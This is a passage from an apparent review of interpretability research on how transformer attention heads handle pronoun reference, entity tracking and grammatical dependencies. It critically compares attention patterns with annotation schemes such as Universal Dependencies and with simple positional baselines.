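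The circuit also suggests how to mislead the model. Suppose a text first mentions John and Mary's trip to the store, then adds that Mary had a good day, and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". Both names now occur twice, so repetition no longer singles out John. A reader who keeps track of the people still expects "Mary". GPT-2 rated "John" more likely than "Mary" in 23.4% of such texts, compared with 0.7% of texts without the added sentence. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead of Mary's, the figure was only 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors.

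### Pronouns in newer decoder-only models

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) looked for attention heads that deal with pronouns directly. Their prompts resemble "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where the next word could be "them" or "her". In Qwen3-1.7B, attention head 6 in layer 13 attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John". "Her" comes two tokens after "Mary" and "he" comes seven tokens after "John", so the head can't be making both links by always attending the same number of tokens back.

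Gender agreement could produce them, because in this sentence each pronoun has only one preceding person of the right gender. The researchers varied the genders at random, so some of their prompts must contain two people who fit the same pronoun. Those prompts could distinguish agreement from reference, but the main analysis shows the attention head's pattern without scoring those prompts separately.

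When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the prompt, the same attention head spread its attention over "Mary and her sister", with the most on "sister" and "and". A plural pronoun's antecedent has several words, and a test based on the most-attended word would capture only one of them.

Two other attention heads, in layer 23, help choose the pronoun in roughly the way name movers choose a name. At the last word of the prompt, one of them attends to both Mary and the sister. When the prompt mentions a bike instead of the sister, that head attends only to Mary, and the model tends to continue with a singular pronoun. The researchers found similar attention heads in GPT2-medium.

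Short passages can also test whether a model follows reference or relies on simpler cues. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses passages about two people. In one, the first sentence refers to a technician as "he" and the second refers to a customer as "she". The third returns to the technician: "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." The correct pronoun is "he", but a model might predict "she" because it is the most recent pronoun, or "he" only because of a stereotype about technicians.

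To find the attention heads involved, they swapped the order of the technician's and the customer's sentences and copied the activity of one head at a time from one version into the other. A small group of heads favoured the technician's pronoun. Disabling 11 of these in OLMo-2-1B lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads lowered it by only 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the heads found this way had no larger effect than disabling random ones.

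Trinley and colleagues conclude that the pronoun given in the text and the stereotypical pronoun reach the answer by the same route, so these are not clearly coreference heads. In the example both pronouns are "he", so a drop in accuracy can't distinguish between them. The researchers also fitted a small statistical model that predicted each language model's choices from three tendencies: to use the pronoun given for that person, the latest pronoun, or the stereotypical one. Leaving out the first tendency often made no difference to the fit and sometimes improved it, so the language models' choices depended mainly on recency and stereotype.

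### Boxes and their contents

Related research on entity tracking tests whether a model can keep track of what is true of a thing as the text goes on. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions such as "the peach is in Box 1", followed by changes and the unfinished sentence "Box 1 contains the". They found four groups of attention heads that work in a chain. One group attends from the box's label in the final sentence to an earlier occurrence of the same label, and passes on the object's position in the text. The last group uses this position to attend to the object and make it more probable as the next word.

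The model doesn't seem to keep a running record of all the boxes. Simple classifiers given its vector for the final "the" predicted whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but they correctly placed objects across all seven boxes less than 30% of the time. The model appears to collect the relevant facts only when the final sentence names the box. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) also finds that this step depends on the name in the question. Blocking attention from the last token to that name in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%, and also blocking attention to the token after the name reduced it to 6%.

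In these texts the same label always means the same box, so following repeated words gives the same result as following reference. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used a task where matching labels is not enough. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S contains a sock, and the text then swaps their contents. The correct answer to "What does Box R contain?" is now the sock, but going back to the earlier "R" leads to the rabbit.

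With only 38 of its 672 attention heads intact, Gemma-2-9B answered 89% of these questions correctly, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. The researchers took the attention weights of one group of these heads from a text that described Box S before Box R, and used them on the original text. This shifted the model towards "rabbit", the object in the position where the other text had its answer. These heads therefore select a position in the text rather than a matching word. This tracking is more flexible than detecting duplicates, but the task names every box, so the model never has to work out what a pronoun or description refers to.

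### Identity chains in Pythia-1.4B

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, make a more direct claim about chains of reference. They gave Pythia-1.4B, a decoder-only model with public training checkpoints, chains of identity statements of the form "The Alpha is the Bravo." They selected the attention head that put the most weight on the correct antecedents at the end of training (step 143,000), then examined the same head at steps 1,000 and 20,000. At all three steps, the head's table of attention weights shows a diagonal line, which they interpret as each name pointing to its predecessor in the chain.

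A rule that always looks back the same number of tokens would draw the same line. Suppose that every word is one token and that each sentence begins with the name that ended the last one:

| Token | The | Alpha | is | the | Bravo | . | The | Bravo | is | the | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The names are at positions 2, 5, 8 and 11, so each is three tokens after the one before, whether the two are the same name or are joined by "is". An attention head that always attended three tokens back would follow every link without responding to the names. A positional rule would also explain why the diagonal is already there at step 1,000.

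Changing the order of the sentences would separate the two explanations. In "The Bravo is the Charlie. The Alpha is the Bravo", the second "Bravo" is nine tokens after the first, and the token three places back is "Alpha". Adding words between the names would also separate them. Zhao and Du describe no such control for the attention patterns, so the diagonal could still reflect a fixed-distance rule. They do shuffle chains in a separate experiment, but it uses a smaller Pythia model and measures gradients.

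Their code examples have the same weakness. In "a = 42; b = a; c = b;", each variable on the right of an equals sign appears six tokens after its definition, if each symbol counts as one token.

At the end of training, the first column of the table for the English chains also strengthens. Zhao and Du take this as a sign that the model combines several steps of the chain. If that column includes the first token of the text, an attention sink is a simpler explanation.

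The paper has better evidence from larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers selected eight attention heads that attend from a variable in real program code to its definition. Disabling them lowered accuracy at filling in missing Python variables from 33.5% to 26.5%, while disabling eight random heads lowered it to 29.5%. The distance between a variable and its definition varies in real code, so the selected heads are unlikely to be simply attending a fixed distance back. They could still be attending to earlier occurrences of the same name, because a variable normally has the same name in both places.

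## Do attention heads divide up grammar as linguists do?

Relation accuracy measures attention heads against relations that linguists defined for purposes such as comparing languages. BERT was not trained on these relations, so its attention heads could link related words without sorting the links as linguists do. Limisiewicz and colleagues compared the English BERT-base with Universal Dependencies (UD) to look for such mismatches. An attention head may link a different pair of words than the annotators did, cover only part of a relation, or cover several relations.

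### Links to a different word

In "the company's shares", Stanford Dependencies makes "shares" the governor of "company" and attaches "'s" to "company". In BERT's attention head 7-6, "'s" rather than "company" attends to "shares". Clark and colleagues counted this as correct. They present the mismatch as a sign that BERT learned its syntactic behaviour as a by-product of training, "not by copying a human design".

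The annotation is also inconsistent here. In "the shares of the company", the same scheme attaches "of" to "shares" and "company" to "of". If it treated "'s" the same way, its annotation would match the attention head's pattern.

For UD, Limisiewicz and colleagues found three constructions in which BERT's attention weights regularly differ from the annotation. They rewrote the annotation to match:

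| Construction | Example | UD | Adapted annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula (a form of "be" that links two expressions) | the cat is an animal | "animal" governs "cat" and "is" | "is" governs "cat" and "animal" |
| "There" as subject | there is a spoon | "spoon" is the subject | "there" is the subject and "spoon" an object |
| Coordination | apples, oranges and pears | "apples" governs "oranges" and "pears" | "apples" governs "oranges", which governs "pears" |

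Attention from "is" to "cat" counts as an error under UD, where the governor of "cat" is "animal", but as correct under the adapted annotation. With up to four attention heads combined, the change raised accuracy for attention from verbs to their subjects from 70.1% to 76.0%.

However, the change also makes subjects easier to find by position. UD puts the governor of "cat" three words to its right, while the adapted version puts it right next to "cat". The positional baseline for subjects rose from 24.6% to 45.8%, so the attention heads' margin over it fell from 45.5 points to 30.2. The 24.6% figure looks doubtful, because Ravishankar and colleagues measured 39% with ordinary UD annotation on the same English sentences. With their figure, the margin would be about 31 points before the change and 30 after it. With either figure, the change helped the attention heads no more than it helped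 a rule based only on position.

The results for other relations are similar. Across the twelve relations that don't involve whole clauses, average accuracy rose by 0.7 points and the average baseline by 3.7. Accuracy for objects fell from 90.8% to 89.3%, probably because words like "spoon" now count as objects. Accuracy for clausal subjects fell from 58.6% to 24.1%, but judging by the percentages, the treebank probably has only about 30 of them.

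The researchers also chose the three changes after inspecting BERT's attention weights, so some improvement was to be expected, and the scores are only weak evidence that the adapted annotation describes BERT better overall. With copulas, BERT tends to connect the subject to "is", as many traditional grammars do, and this observation is more informative than the scores. The coordination case is less informative, since UD's own designers regard those links as a technical device.

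### One relation across several attention heads

UD has a single relation for adjectives that modify nouns, so in "a stable, green economy", both "stable" and "green" have the same relation to "economy". Limisiewicz and colleagues found that different attention heads in BERT follow this relation at different distances. Head 9 in layer 3 links an adjective to a noun at most two positions away, as with "green". Head 10 in layer 7 links an adjective to a more distant noun, as with "stable", which is separated from "economy" by a comma and another adjective. Objects show a similar split. Head 9 in layer 7 links them to nearby verbs, and head 8 in layer 3 links them to more distant ones.

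If the heads in this study are numbered one lower than in Clark and colleagues, as the earlier matches suggest, the attention head for distant adjectives is their 8-11, which is also the most accurate head for determiners. It would make sense for one head to handle both. Linguists put "a" and "stable" in different classes, but to get from either word to "economy", the head has to skip the other modifiers in between.

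To cover a whole relation, the researchers combined attention heads with a simple search. They ran it separately for each relation and direction:

1. Measure the relation accuracy of all 144 attention heads on 1,000 automatically parsed sentences, and sort them from best to worst.
2. Start with the best one. Go down the list, averaging each candidate's attention weights with those already chosen, and keep the candidate if the average is more accurate than before.
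3. Once the set has four members, let a new candidate in only if replacing one of them raises the accuracy.

An example with invented weights shows why the average of two attention heads can do better than either head alone. The "near" head specialises in nearby adjectives and the "distant" head in distant ones.

| Attending word | Candidate | Near | Distant | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | economy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
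| green | stable | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| stable | economy | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.475 |
| stable | green | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.225 |

Averaging the two attention heads gives the right answer for both words, even though the near head is wrong about "stable" and the distant head is wrong about "green". This works as long as each head spreads its weight when it is wrong and concentrates it when it is right.

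For each relation, the table compares the best single attention head with the combined set, taking the better direction and using the adapted annotation:

| Relation | Baseline (%) | One attention head (%) | Up to four (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverbial clause | 9.3 | 26.7 | 40.7 | 14.0 |
| Subject | 45.8 | 62.7 | 76.0 | 13.3 |
| Nominal modifier | 25.4 | 41.5 | 54.7 | 13.2 |
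| Conjunct | 31.7 | 47.4 | 58.8 | 11.4 |
| Clause marker | 53.7 | 66.2 | 73.5 | 7.3 |
| Preposition and its noun | 36.4 | 83.0 | 88.4 | 5.4 |
| Object | 39.2 | 84.9 | 89.3 | 4.4 |
| Auxiliary | 69.2 | 90.9 | 94.5 | 3.6 |
| Adjectival modifier | 78.3 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 3.2 |
| Determiner | 56.5 | 95.2 | 97.2 | 2.0 |

Adjectives and objects are the clearest examples of a split, but they gain only three or four points. Most adjectives are right next to their noun, so one attention head already covers nearly all of them. The size of the split is unknown because the researchers illustrate it with sample sentences and don't report separate accuracies for near and distant pairs.

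Averaging attention heads helps much more with subjects, but it isn't clear what each head contributes. Averaging can help even if the heads don't divide up the work, because heads that make different random errors partly cancel each other's mistakes out. The gain therefore shows that no single head holds all the information about subjects, but not that one handles, say, pronoun subjects and another handles long noun phrases. Two heads were clearly better than one, and for most relations using more than two made little difference.

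### Do the labels help in building whole trees?

To build whole trees from these combined sets, Limisiewicz and colleagues merged the weights for both directions into one table for each of the twelve non-clausal relations. For every pair of words, they took the largest value from the twelve tables and noted which relation it came from. A maximum spanning tree algorithm then chose the final links. With ordinary UD annotation, the combined sets raised the UAS of the trees from 37.4% to 52.0%.

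The same experiment also tested whether UD's relations are a useful way to sort attention heads. The researchers repeated the search without labels, choosing one set of up to four heads per direction for all links together. These eight heads reached a UAS of 51.2%. Sorting by relation used 48 heads and raised the UAS by only 0.8 points.

Only 21.7% of words received both the right governor and the right label, so more than half of the correctly attached words had the wrong label. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the method can't label clausal relations, for which it has no tables. The method also isn't given each word's relation in advance, so every extra table brings in some wrong links along with the right ones. Even so, one would expect more accurate labels if each relation had its own attention heads.

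### Several relations in one attention head

The 48 attention heads filled up to 96 places because many served more than one relation. In the sentence "The new law will pass", Universal Dependencies (UD) links "the" to "law" as a determiner, "new" to "law" as an adjective and "will" to "pass" as an auxiliary. Limisiewicz and colleagues show two heads in English BERT that find the governor in all three relations.

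These attention heads don't concentrate on any one part of speech, such as nouns. The researchers describe them as tending to find the root of a phrase, meaning its main word. That description groups together words that grammar separates, since determiners and adjectives belong to noun phrases and auxiliaries to verb phrases. Objects and noun modifiers also share an attention head, although UD attaches "oil" to a verb in "sold oil" and to a noun in "the price of oil".

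Clark and colleagues also found overlaps, though they didn't search for them. Their table lists the best attention head for each of fourteen relations, and only nine different heads appear in it. Head 4-10 is best for adjectives, noun compounds, auxiliaries and passive auxiliaries, and head 8-2 is best for both subjects and clause markers.

In the four relations of attention head 4-10, the governor usually follows the dependent, often immediately. An attention head that always attended to the next word would do fairly well on most of them. But on passive auxiliaries 4-10 beats that strategy by 42 points, so it must often skip intervening words, as in "was recently sold". Saying that it attends to the main word later in the phrase would describe its behaviour better than any of the four labels, although nobody has tested that description on its own.

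### A statistical test for multiple roles

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, tested how often one attention head has several roles. For each role they defined a "sieve", the set of tokens that an attention head with that role should attend to. For the object role, the sieve of an object contains its verb. For the local role, it contains all tokens at most two positions away. They then compared the average weight on the sieve *S* with the average weight on all *n* tokens:

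$$\text{sieve bias} = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}}$$

The weights from a token add up to 1, so in a text of *n* tokens the denominator is 1/*n*. For 40 tokens it is 0.025, so a weight of 0.1 from an object to its verb is a sieve bias of 4. An attention head that weights all tokens roughly equally has a bias of about 1.

The researchers assigned a role to an attention head only if the average bias over 1,000 texts was significantly above 3. They used a significance test because the scores varied widely between texts, and a few extreme values could push the average above the threshold. They tested each role separately, so a head could have several roles or none. They studied four versions of a BERT-base that they had trained themselves, each further trained on a different task.

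On average, 73% of attention heads had the delimiter role, meaning they attended to the start marker or separators, and 9% had no role. Of the heads with a grammatical role, an average of 71% were also local, ranging from 42% to 89% depending on the task. When the researchers divided the roles into nine narrower ones, one head in layer 7 had eight of them, including at least three grammatical ones, since the nine include subjects, objects, adjectives and adverbs.

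These results probably overstate how many grammatical roles an attention head has, because the test has no positional baseline. If a head spread its weight evenly over the five tokens around each word, including the word itself, each of the five would get a weight of 0.2. In a text of 40 tokens, any grammatical partner within two positions would then have a sieve bias of 8. The test could therefore classify the head as an adjective specialist even though it responds only to position.

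The overlap between particular roles fits this explanation. Pande and colleagues found that attention heads for subjects often attended to following tokens and heads for objects to preceding ones, where English usually puts the verb. The significance test rules out a few unusual texts as the cause of the result, but it can't separate grammar from word order, because English word order is the same in all the texts.

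Similar merging occurs outside attention heads. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) examines individual components, or units, of the models' vectors and finds that different kinds of agreement, such as between a subject and its verb or a determiner and its noun, share units. Most of these units are in the outputs of the feed-forward networks. Units for relations that often span more words, such as the link between a question word and the gap it fills, are mostly in the outputs of attention. The paper suggests that feed-forward networks handle local dependencies and attention handles long-distance ones. If so, distance would again predict which part of the model handles a relation better than the relation's linguistic category does.

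### Universal Dependencies or its surface-syntactic variant?

Universal Dependencies (UD) may be the wrong grammar to compare attention heads with. In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) compared UD with Surface-Syntactic UD (SUD). In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", UD takes "chased" as the root and links it to "room", while SUD takes "has" as the root and links "chased" to "from".

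They tested multilingual BERT in 13 languages, using the model's vectors, not its attention heads. They used the structural probe for distances and added a second probe that learned each word's depth below the root. Together, the two probes give directed trees, since the shallower word in a linked pair is the governor.

The probes recovered UD trees more accurately, by three points using layer 7 and by four using a mixture of all layers. In Italian and Japanese the difference was more than ten points in the best layers. In Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, the probes recovered the other scheme's trees more accurately in some layers. These three languages mostly use word endings instead of prepositions or similar words, so the two schemes produce nearly the same trees.

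UD's lead over the variant is closely related to the height of the trees. The longest path from the root averages 4.2 links in UD and 5.9 in the variant, and across languages the correlation between this extra height and UD's lead was 0.82. The probes have to reproduce distances and depths, which are larger in taller trees. The lead may therefore come from UD's flatter trees and be weak evidence of whether BERT treats nouns or prepositions as governors. A fully trained parser did about equally well on both schemes, at 89.9% and 89.6%, so the variant's trees are not harder to learn in general.

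BERT's attention heads don't clearly favour either scheme. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that the heads' treatment of copulas and coordination is closer to the surface-syntactic variant, but they wrote their own adaptation because they also saw differences from it. Both schemes include the strong link between a preposition and its noun. They differ in whether the verb connects to the preposition or to the noun, and in the studies by Clark and colleagues and Htut and colleagues, BERT's heads beat the positional baseline by less than ten points on either link.

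### Phrases instead of links between words

Many linguists describe sentences with nested phrases, such as [the dog] [chased [the cat]], rather than links between pairs of words. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) developed a way to extract these phrases from attention weights without training a parser. They assumed that two neighbouring words belong to the same phrase if both attend to similar words.

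The method measures how much each word's row of attention weights differs from the next word's row. It splits the sentence where the difference is largest, then repeats this within each part. For example, the differences in "the dog chased the cat" might be 0.1 between "the" and "dog", 0.6 between "dog" and "chased", 0.4 between "chased" and "the", and 0.1 between "the" and "cat". The first split comes after "dog" and the second after "chased", which gives the correct tree.

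The baseline is a right-branching tree, which always splits off the first remaining word: [the [dog [chased [the cat]]]]. English phrases tend to extend to the right, so this rule finds many of the longer ones. The table gives the overall F1 score, which combines the share of phrases found with the share of proposed phrases that are correct. It then gives the percentage found for each of five phrase types. The sentences come from the Penn Treebank.

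| Method | All phrases (F1) | Noun | Prepositional | Adverb | Verb | Subordinate clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching tree | 39.4 | 24 | 42 | 38 | 71 | 68 |
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42 | 31 | 63 | 28 | 28 |
| Smallest GPT-2 | 37.1 | 47 | 55 | 36 | 27 | 32 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 56 | 38 | 68 | 26 | 35 |

The GPT-2 scores come from one attention head, and the other models' scores come from the average of all heads in a layer. XLNet, a transformer trained to predict the words of a text in varying orders, is the only one of the three that beats the baseline overall, and it does so narrowly. Attention weights from an untrained XLNet score 20.1, so training accounts for about half of its result. All three trained models find more noun phrases than the baseline but far fewer verb phrases and subordinate clauses.

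Kim and colleagues then added a bias that encourages splits early in the sentence. This raised BERT-base to 42.3 and XLNet-base to 48.3, mostly by improving results on verb phrases and subordinate clauses. This gain comes from a rule about English that the researchers supplied, so it isn't evidence about attention.

Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, applied the biased version to each of BERT's attention heads separately. The best head scored 39.47, against 39.46 for the baseline of right-branching trees. But when Luo chose the best head for each type of phrase, the one for noun phrases found 46% of them, compared with 25% for the baseline, and the one for adverb phrases found 65%, compared with 38%. The best heads for prepositional and adjective phrases beat the baseline by 15 to 19 points. Choosing the best of 144 heads may account for a little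 of this improvement, but hardly for gains this large.

An attention head can score highly on a type of phrase without recognising that type. In examples with adjective and adverb phrases, Kim and colleagues found that certain words, including "two", "ago", "too" and "far", had attention patterns unlike those of their neighbours. A few such words could mark off many short phrases. Dependency links could also produce phrases as a side effect. In "the old dog", an attention head that links both "the" and "old" to "dog" gives the two words similar attention patterns, so the method groups them together.

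F1 and UAS measure different things, so we can't compare the scores to tell whether phrases or dependencies fit BERT better. Individual categories score well in both kinds of grammar, but whole trees built from one attention head score barely higher than a simple rule.

### Distinctions that dependency distances leave out

Models may also represent grammatical differences that UD's tree distances don't record. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared three kinds of question:

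- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, "him" or "he" is one link away from the form of "eat" in the UD tree. The researchers trained structural probes on UD distances and measured the distance between the two words in the vectors of 13 decoder-only models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In most layers of every model, the distance was larger in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and smallest in the "think" question. The differences were modest, at roughly 5 to 20% of the distance in the "see" question.

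The extra "to" could explain the larger distance, but word order can't explain the smaller one, since the subject and verb are adjacent in both "he ate" and "him eat". Chen and Chin draw on Noam Chomsky's Minimalist theory, in which the grammar builds sentences in units called phases. A clause with a tensed verb, such as "he ate", is a phase that contains both words, which could explain why they are closer together.

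Tense and agreement could explain the effect more simply, because only "he ate" has a subject that matches a tensed verb. To test this, the researchers left the words of the question unchanged and replaced the model's vector for the main verb with one from a different type of question. They measured the distance between the embedded subject and its verb, and between "what" and the embedded subject, and predicted that one would grow and the other shrink. All the predicted changes appeared in 8 of the 13 models. Agreement in the visible words is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but some doubt remains because the other five models did not show all the changes, and Chen and Chin themselves call phases one possible account.

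Their experiment shows that agreement with UD doesn't fully measure what a model represents about grammar. Because it examined vectors, it doesn't show that any attention head follows phases.

### Do models have categories of their own?

These mismatches may mean that models form their own grammatical categories. One might be "words that come before the main word of their phrase", which would cover the determiners, adjectives and auxiliaries that share attention heads in BERT. Treebanks have no such category, but it could help a model predict words. The small benefit from sorting attention heads by UD relation also fits this interpretation.

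Alternatively, the annotation may be partly arbitrary and the test too coarse. Kulmizev and colleagues warn against mistaking an annotation scheme's theoretical choices for scientific fact. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) extracted dependency trees from BERT without training a parser and found, by manual inspection, that departures from the annotation "can also be syntactically valid". The most-attended-word test counts a link to a defensible alternative as an error, just like a link to an unrelated word.

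This second reading explains the mismatches over "'s" and copulas well, since a different but reasonable scheme would match BERT. It doesn't explain why near and distant adjectives involve different attention heads, because no common scheme separates them, and it can't by itself explain why auxiliaries share heads with adjectives. But these last two patterns need not be grammatical categories. A head may work only over a certain distance because of how the model represents position, and two relations may share a head because English puts their words in the same order.

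There is also evidence that models separate relations much as linguists do. A study by Chi and colleagues, cited in *CxGBERT* (2020), found that multilingual BERT's representations of dependency labels largely agree with UD's classification. Those representations are vectors that can combine the output of many attention heads, so the heads themselves may still divide up relations more loosely. Ravishankar and colleagues trained multilingual BERT on annotated trees and showed that attention heads can follow UD more closely than they normally do.

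If a model has its own grammatical category, that category should predict how attention heads behave in cases that researchers didn't use to find it. For example, if the attention heads shared by determiners, adjectives and auxiliaries link words to the main word of their phrase, they should also link "three" to "dogs" in "three old dogs", and do so more often than a rule based on position would. Limisiewicz and colleagues found an attention head that identifies the noun for 75.9% of numerals, against a baseline of 57.9%, but they don't report whether it is one of the shared heads.

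## Do attention heads link words that are two or three grammatical steps apart?

The most-attended-word test counts a pair of words only if the treebank joins them directly, so an attention head that consistently connected words two relations apart would score zero. Sashida and colleagues looked for such heads by also scoring paths of two or three relations in Universal Dependencies (UD). They tested three decoder-only models (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B) and BERT-large.

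The main example is "He sat on the chair". In Universal Dependencies (UD), "sat" governs "chair" and "chair" governs "on", so "sat" and "on" are two steps apart even though they are next to each other in the sentence. Some attention heads attend strongly from "on" to "sat".

In a decoder-only model, such an attention head can't have linked "on" to "sat" by way of "chair". The model masks "chair" when it computes the attention weights from "on", so those weights would be the same if the sentence continued with "the floor". Sashida and colleagues call these paths "routes", but the attention head makes a single link, and the two steps exist only in the annotation.

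### Scores for paths and single relations

The researchers joined relations end to end in the training sentences of the English Web Treebank and kept every combination that occurred at least 50 times. Some of these paths have three steps, such as the one from "placed" through "book" and "science" to "of" in "placed a book of science on the shelf". But to compare paths with single relations, they chose nine relations that usually occur as part of a longer path, and all nine matching paths have two steps. They give no accuracies for three-step paths.

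Verbs with a preposition and a noun are the most common case. The treebank has 9,150 direct links between a verb and an oblique noun such as "chair", and 9,095 paths that continue to a preposition, so both scores cover nearly the same phrases. The table shows the accuracy of each model's best attention head for each link, ignoring which word is the governor:

| Model | Verb and preposition, two steps (%) | Verb and noun, one step (%) | Preposition and noun, one step (%) |
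|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5 | 31.1 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 26.6 | 48.6 |
| BERT-large | 68.8 | 31.3 | 89.3 |

In every model, the best attention head for "sat" and "on", which are two grammatical steps apart, is far more accurate than the best one for "sat" and "chair", which are one step apart. But in Llama 3 and BERT-large, the one-step link between "on" and "chair" scores higher than the two-step link between "sat" and "on".

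The formula for decoder-only models includes the first token, which is often an attention sink. An attention head that gave 0.5 of its attention to the first token and 0.4 to "sat" would count as wrong, so these scores may be too low.

In all three decoder-only models, each of the nine paths scores higher than the single relation it starts with, though sometimes only slightly. In BERT-large, seven of the nine do. The highest scores are for pairs like "going" and "to" in "going to get better", where "going" governs "get" and "get" governs "to". The best attention heads find between 92% and 97% of these pairs.

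### Does it matter that the models see only earlier words?

BERT-large differs mainly in how well it links small words to the words they belong to. It finds 89.3% of the links between prepositions and nouns. It also does better on the link between "and" and the word after it (63.9%) than on the path from "and" to the word before it (59.4%), whereas the decoder-only models do better on the path.

Sashida and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word favours short links to words that are already available. At "on", a decoder-only model can't yet attend to "chair", but the verb "sat" helps it predict what follows. BERT can attend from "on" to "chair", so it may depend less on the verb.

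This could explain the low scores for prepositions and nouns in GPT-2 XL and Qwen3, although Llama 3 has the same restriction and reaches 73.7%. It doesn't explain why verbs are easier to link to prepositions than to nouns, because BERT sees the whole sentence and still has a 37.5-point gap between the two, compared with 30.6 for GPT-2 XL. The comparison also favours BERT, whose scoring gives each link two chances. Training the same model with and without masking would be a better test, but the researchers didn't do this.

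### Are the two words simply close together?

Many of these paths connect neighbouring words, which an attention head could link by always attending to the previous word. Sashida and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores without adjacent pairs for three of the nine paths and concluded that the main patterns persist. Their figures only partly support this. In the table, the coordination path links "and" to the word before it ("apples" in "apples and pears"), while the competing single relation links "apples" to "pears".

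| Path | Model | Path, all pairs (%) | Path, non-adjacent (%) | Single relation, non-adjacent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and preposition | GPT-2 XL | 71.1 | 56.6 | 40.7 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 69.5 | 48.8 | 31.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 56.3 | 26.2 |
| Coordination | GPT-2 XL | 45.6 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 51.9 | 36.1 | 47.8 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 48.5 | 31.9 | 45.6 |
| Noun and preposition | GPT-2 XL | 76.4 | 37.3 | 42.6 |
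| | Llama 3 8B | 82.9 | 41.5 | 45.1 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 78.8 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

The order reverses in five of the nine comparisons. It reverses in all three models for coordination, and in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 for nouns and prepositions, as in "the head of the firm". The path from verb to preposition stays ahead in all three models.

The researchers give no positional baseline, but one can be worked out from their counts. Removing adjacent pairs leaves only 1,022 of the 6,883 paths from noun to preposition, so always choosing the previous word would be right 85.2% of the time. No attention head in the three decoder-only models does as well as this rule. The best attention heads beat the rule by 15 to 23 points for verbs and prepositions, where it is right 47.7% of the time, and by 4 to 10 points for coordination, where it is right 41.9% of the time.

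Even the result for verbs and prepositions may reflect distance. The preposition normally comes before its noun, so it is still closer to the verb after adjacent pairs are removed. In "sat quietly on the chair", "on" is two words from "sat" and "chair" is four. Sashida and colleagues point out that the words in a path are typically closer together than those in the matching single relation. A fairer test would compare pairs at equal distances. For example, it could compare "sat" and "on" in "sat quietly on chairs" with "sat" and "chairs" in "sat on chairs".

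Prepositions may also be easier to recognise than nouns. There are far fewer of them. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* finds in 186 languages that function words, such as prepositions and determiners, combine with a narrower range of word classes than content words do. *Chair* is one of thousands of nouns that can follow "sat on", and an attention head has to pick it out from the other nouns in the sentence. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* reports that probes do worse on a relation when its governors are more varied, and that distance has a largely separate effect. Variety and distance could therefore both contribute to the gap.

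### A path in one scheme is a single link in another

The number of steps between two words depends on the annotation scheme. Stanford Dependencies links "sat" and "on" directly, so Clark and colleagues scored the pair as an ordinary relation. Their best attention head beat the previous-word rule on that relation by only about five points. The relation also covers prepositions that depend on nouns. With both kinds combined, the previous-word rule scores 63.9% on the English Web Treebank, close to its 61.8% on Clark and colleagues' newspaper text.

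The coordination path is a single link in Stanford Dependencies too. In "Bill is big and honest", an example from de Marneffe and Manning, "big" governs "and". UD version 1 did the same, but Nivre and colleagues explain that version 2 attaches "and" to the word after it. An attention head that links "big" to "and" would therefore have been following a single UD relation under version 1.

Surface-Syntactic UD (SUD) also links "sat" and "on" directly. According to its documentation, it reverses the links for clause markers too, such as "if", "that" and the "to" in "going to get". Five of the nine paths therefore become single links in SUD.

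Three of the nine paths take at least two steps in all of these schemes. They lead to the subject of another clause, as from "wonder" to "he" in "You wonder if he was manipulating the market", or from "post" to "I" in "a post I can relate to". These paths would be the best evidence that heads follow links that no common scheme draws directly, and the best attention heads in decoder-only models find 61% to 69% of the ones in relative clauses. But Sashida and colleagues publish no scores for these paths that exclude adjacent words, such as "post" and "I", so the heads may find some of these links by position alone.

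The researchers acknowledge that a path of several relations in one annotation scheme may be a single relation in another, and they deliberately used only UD. Their result for verbs and prepositions can therefore mean either that attention heads follow longer paths or that the models directly link words that are not directly linked in UD. The second reading is simpler because it requires only one link between two words.

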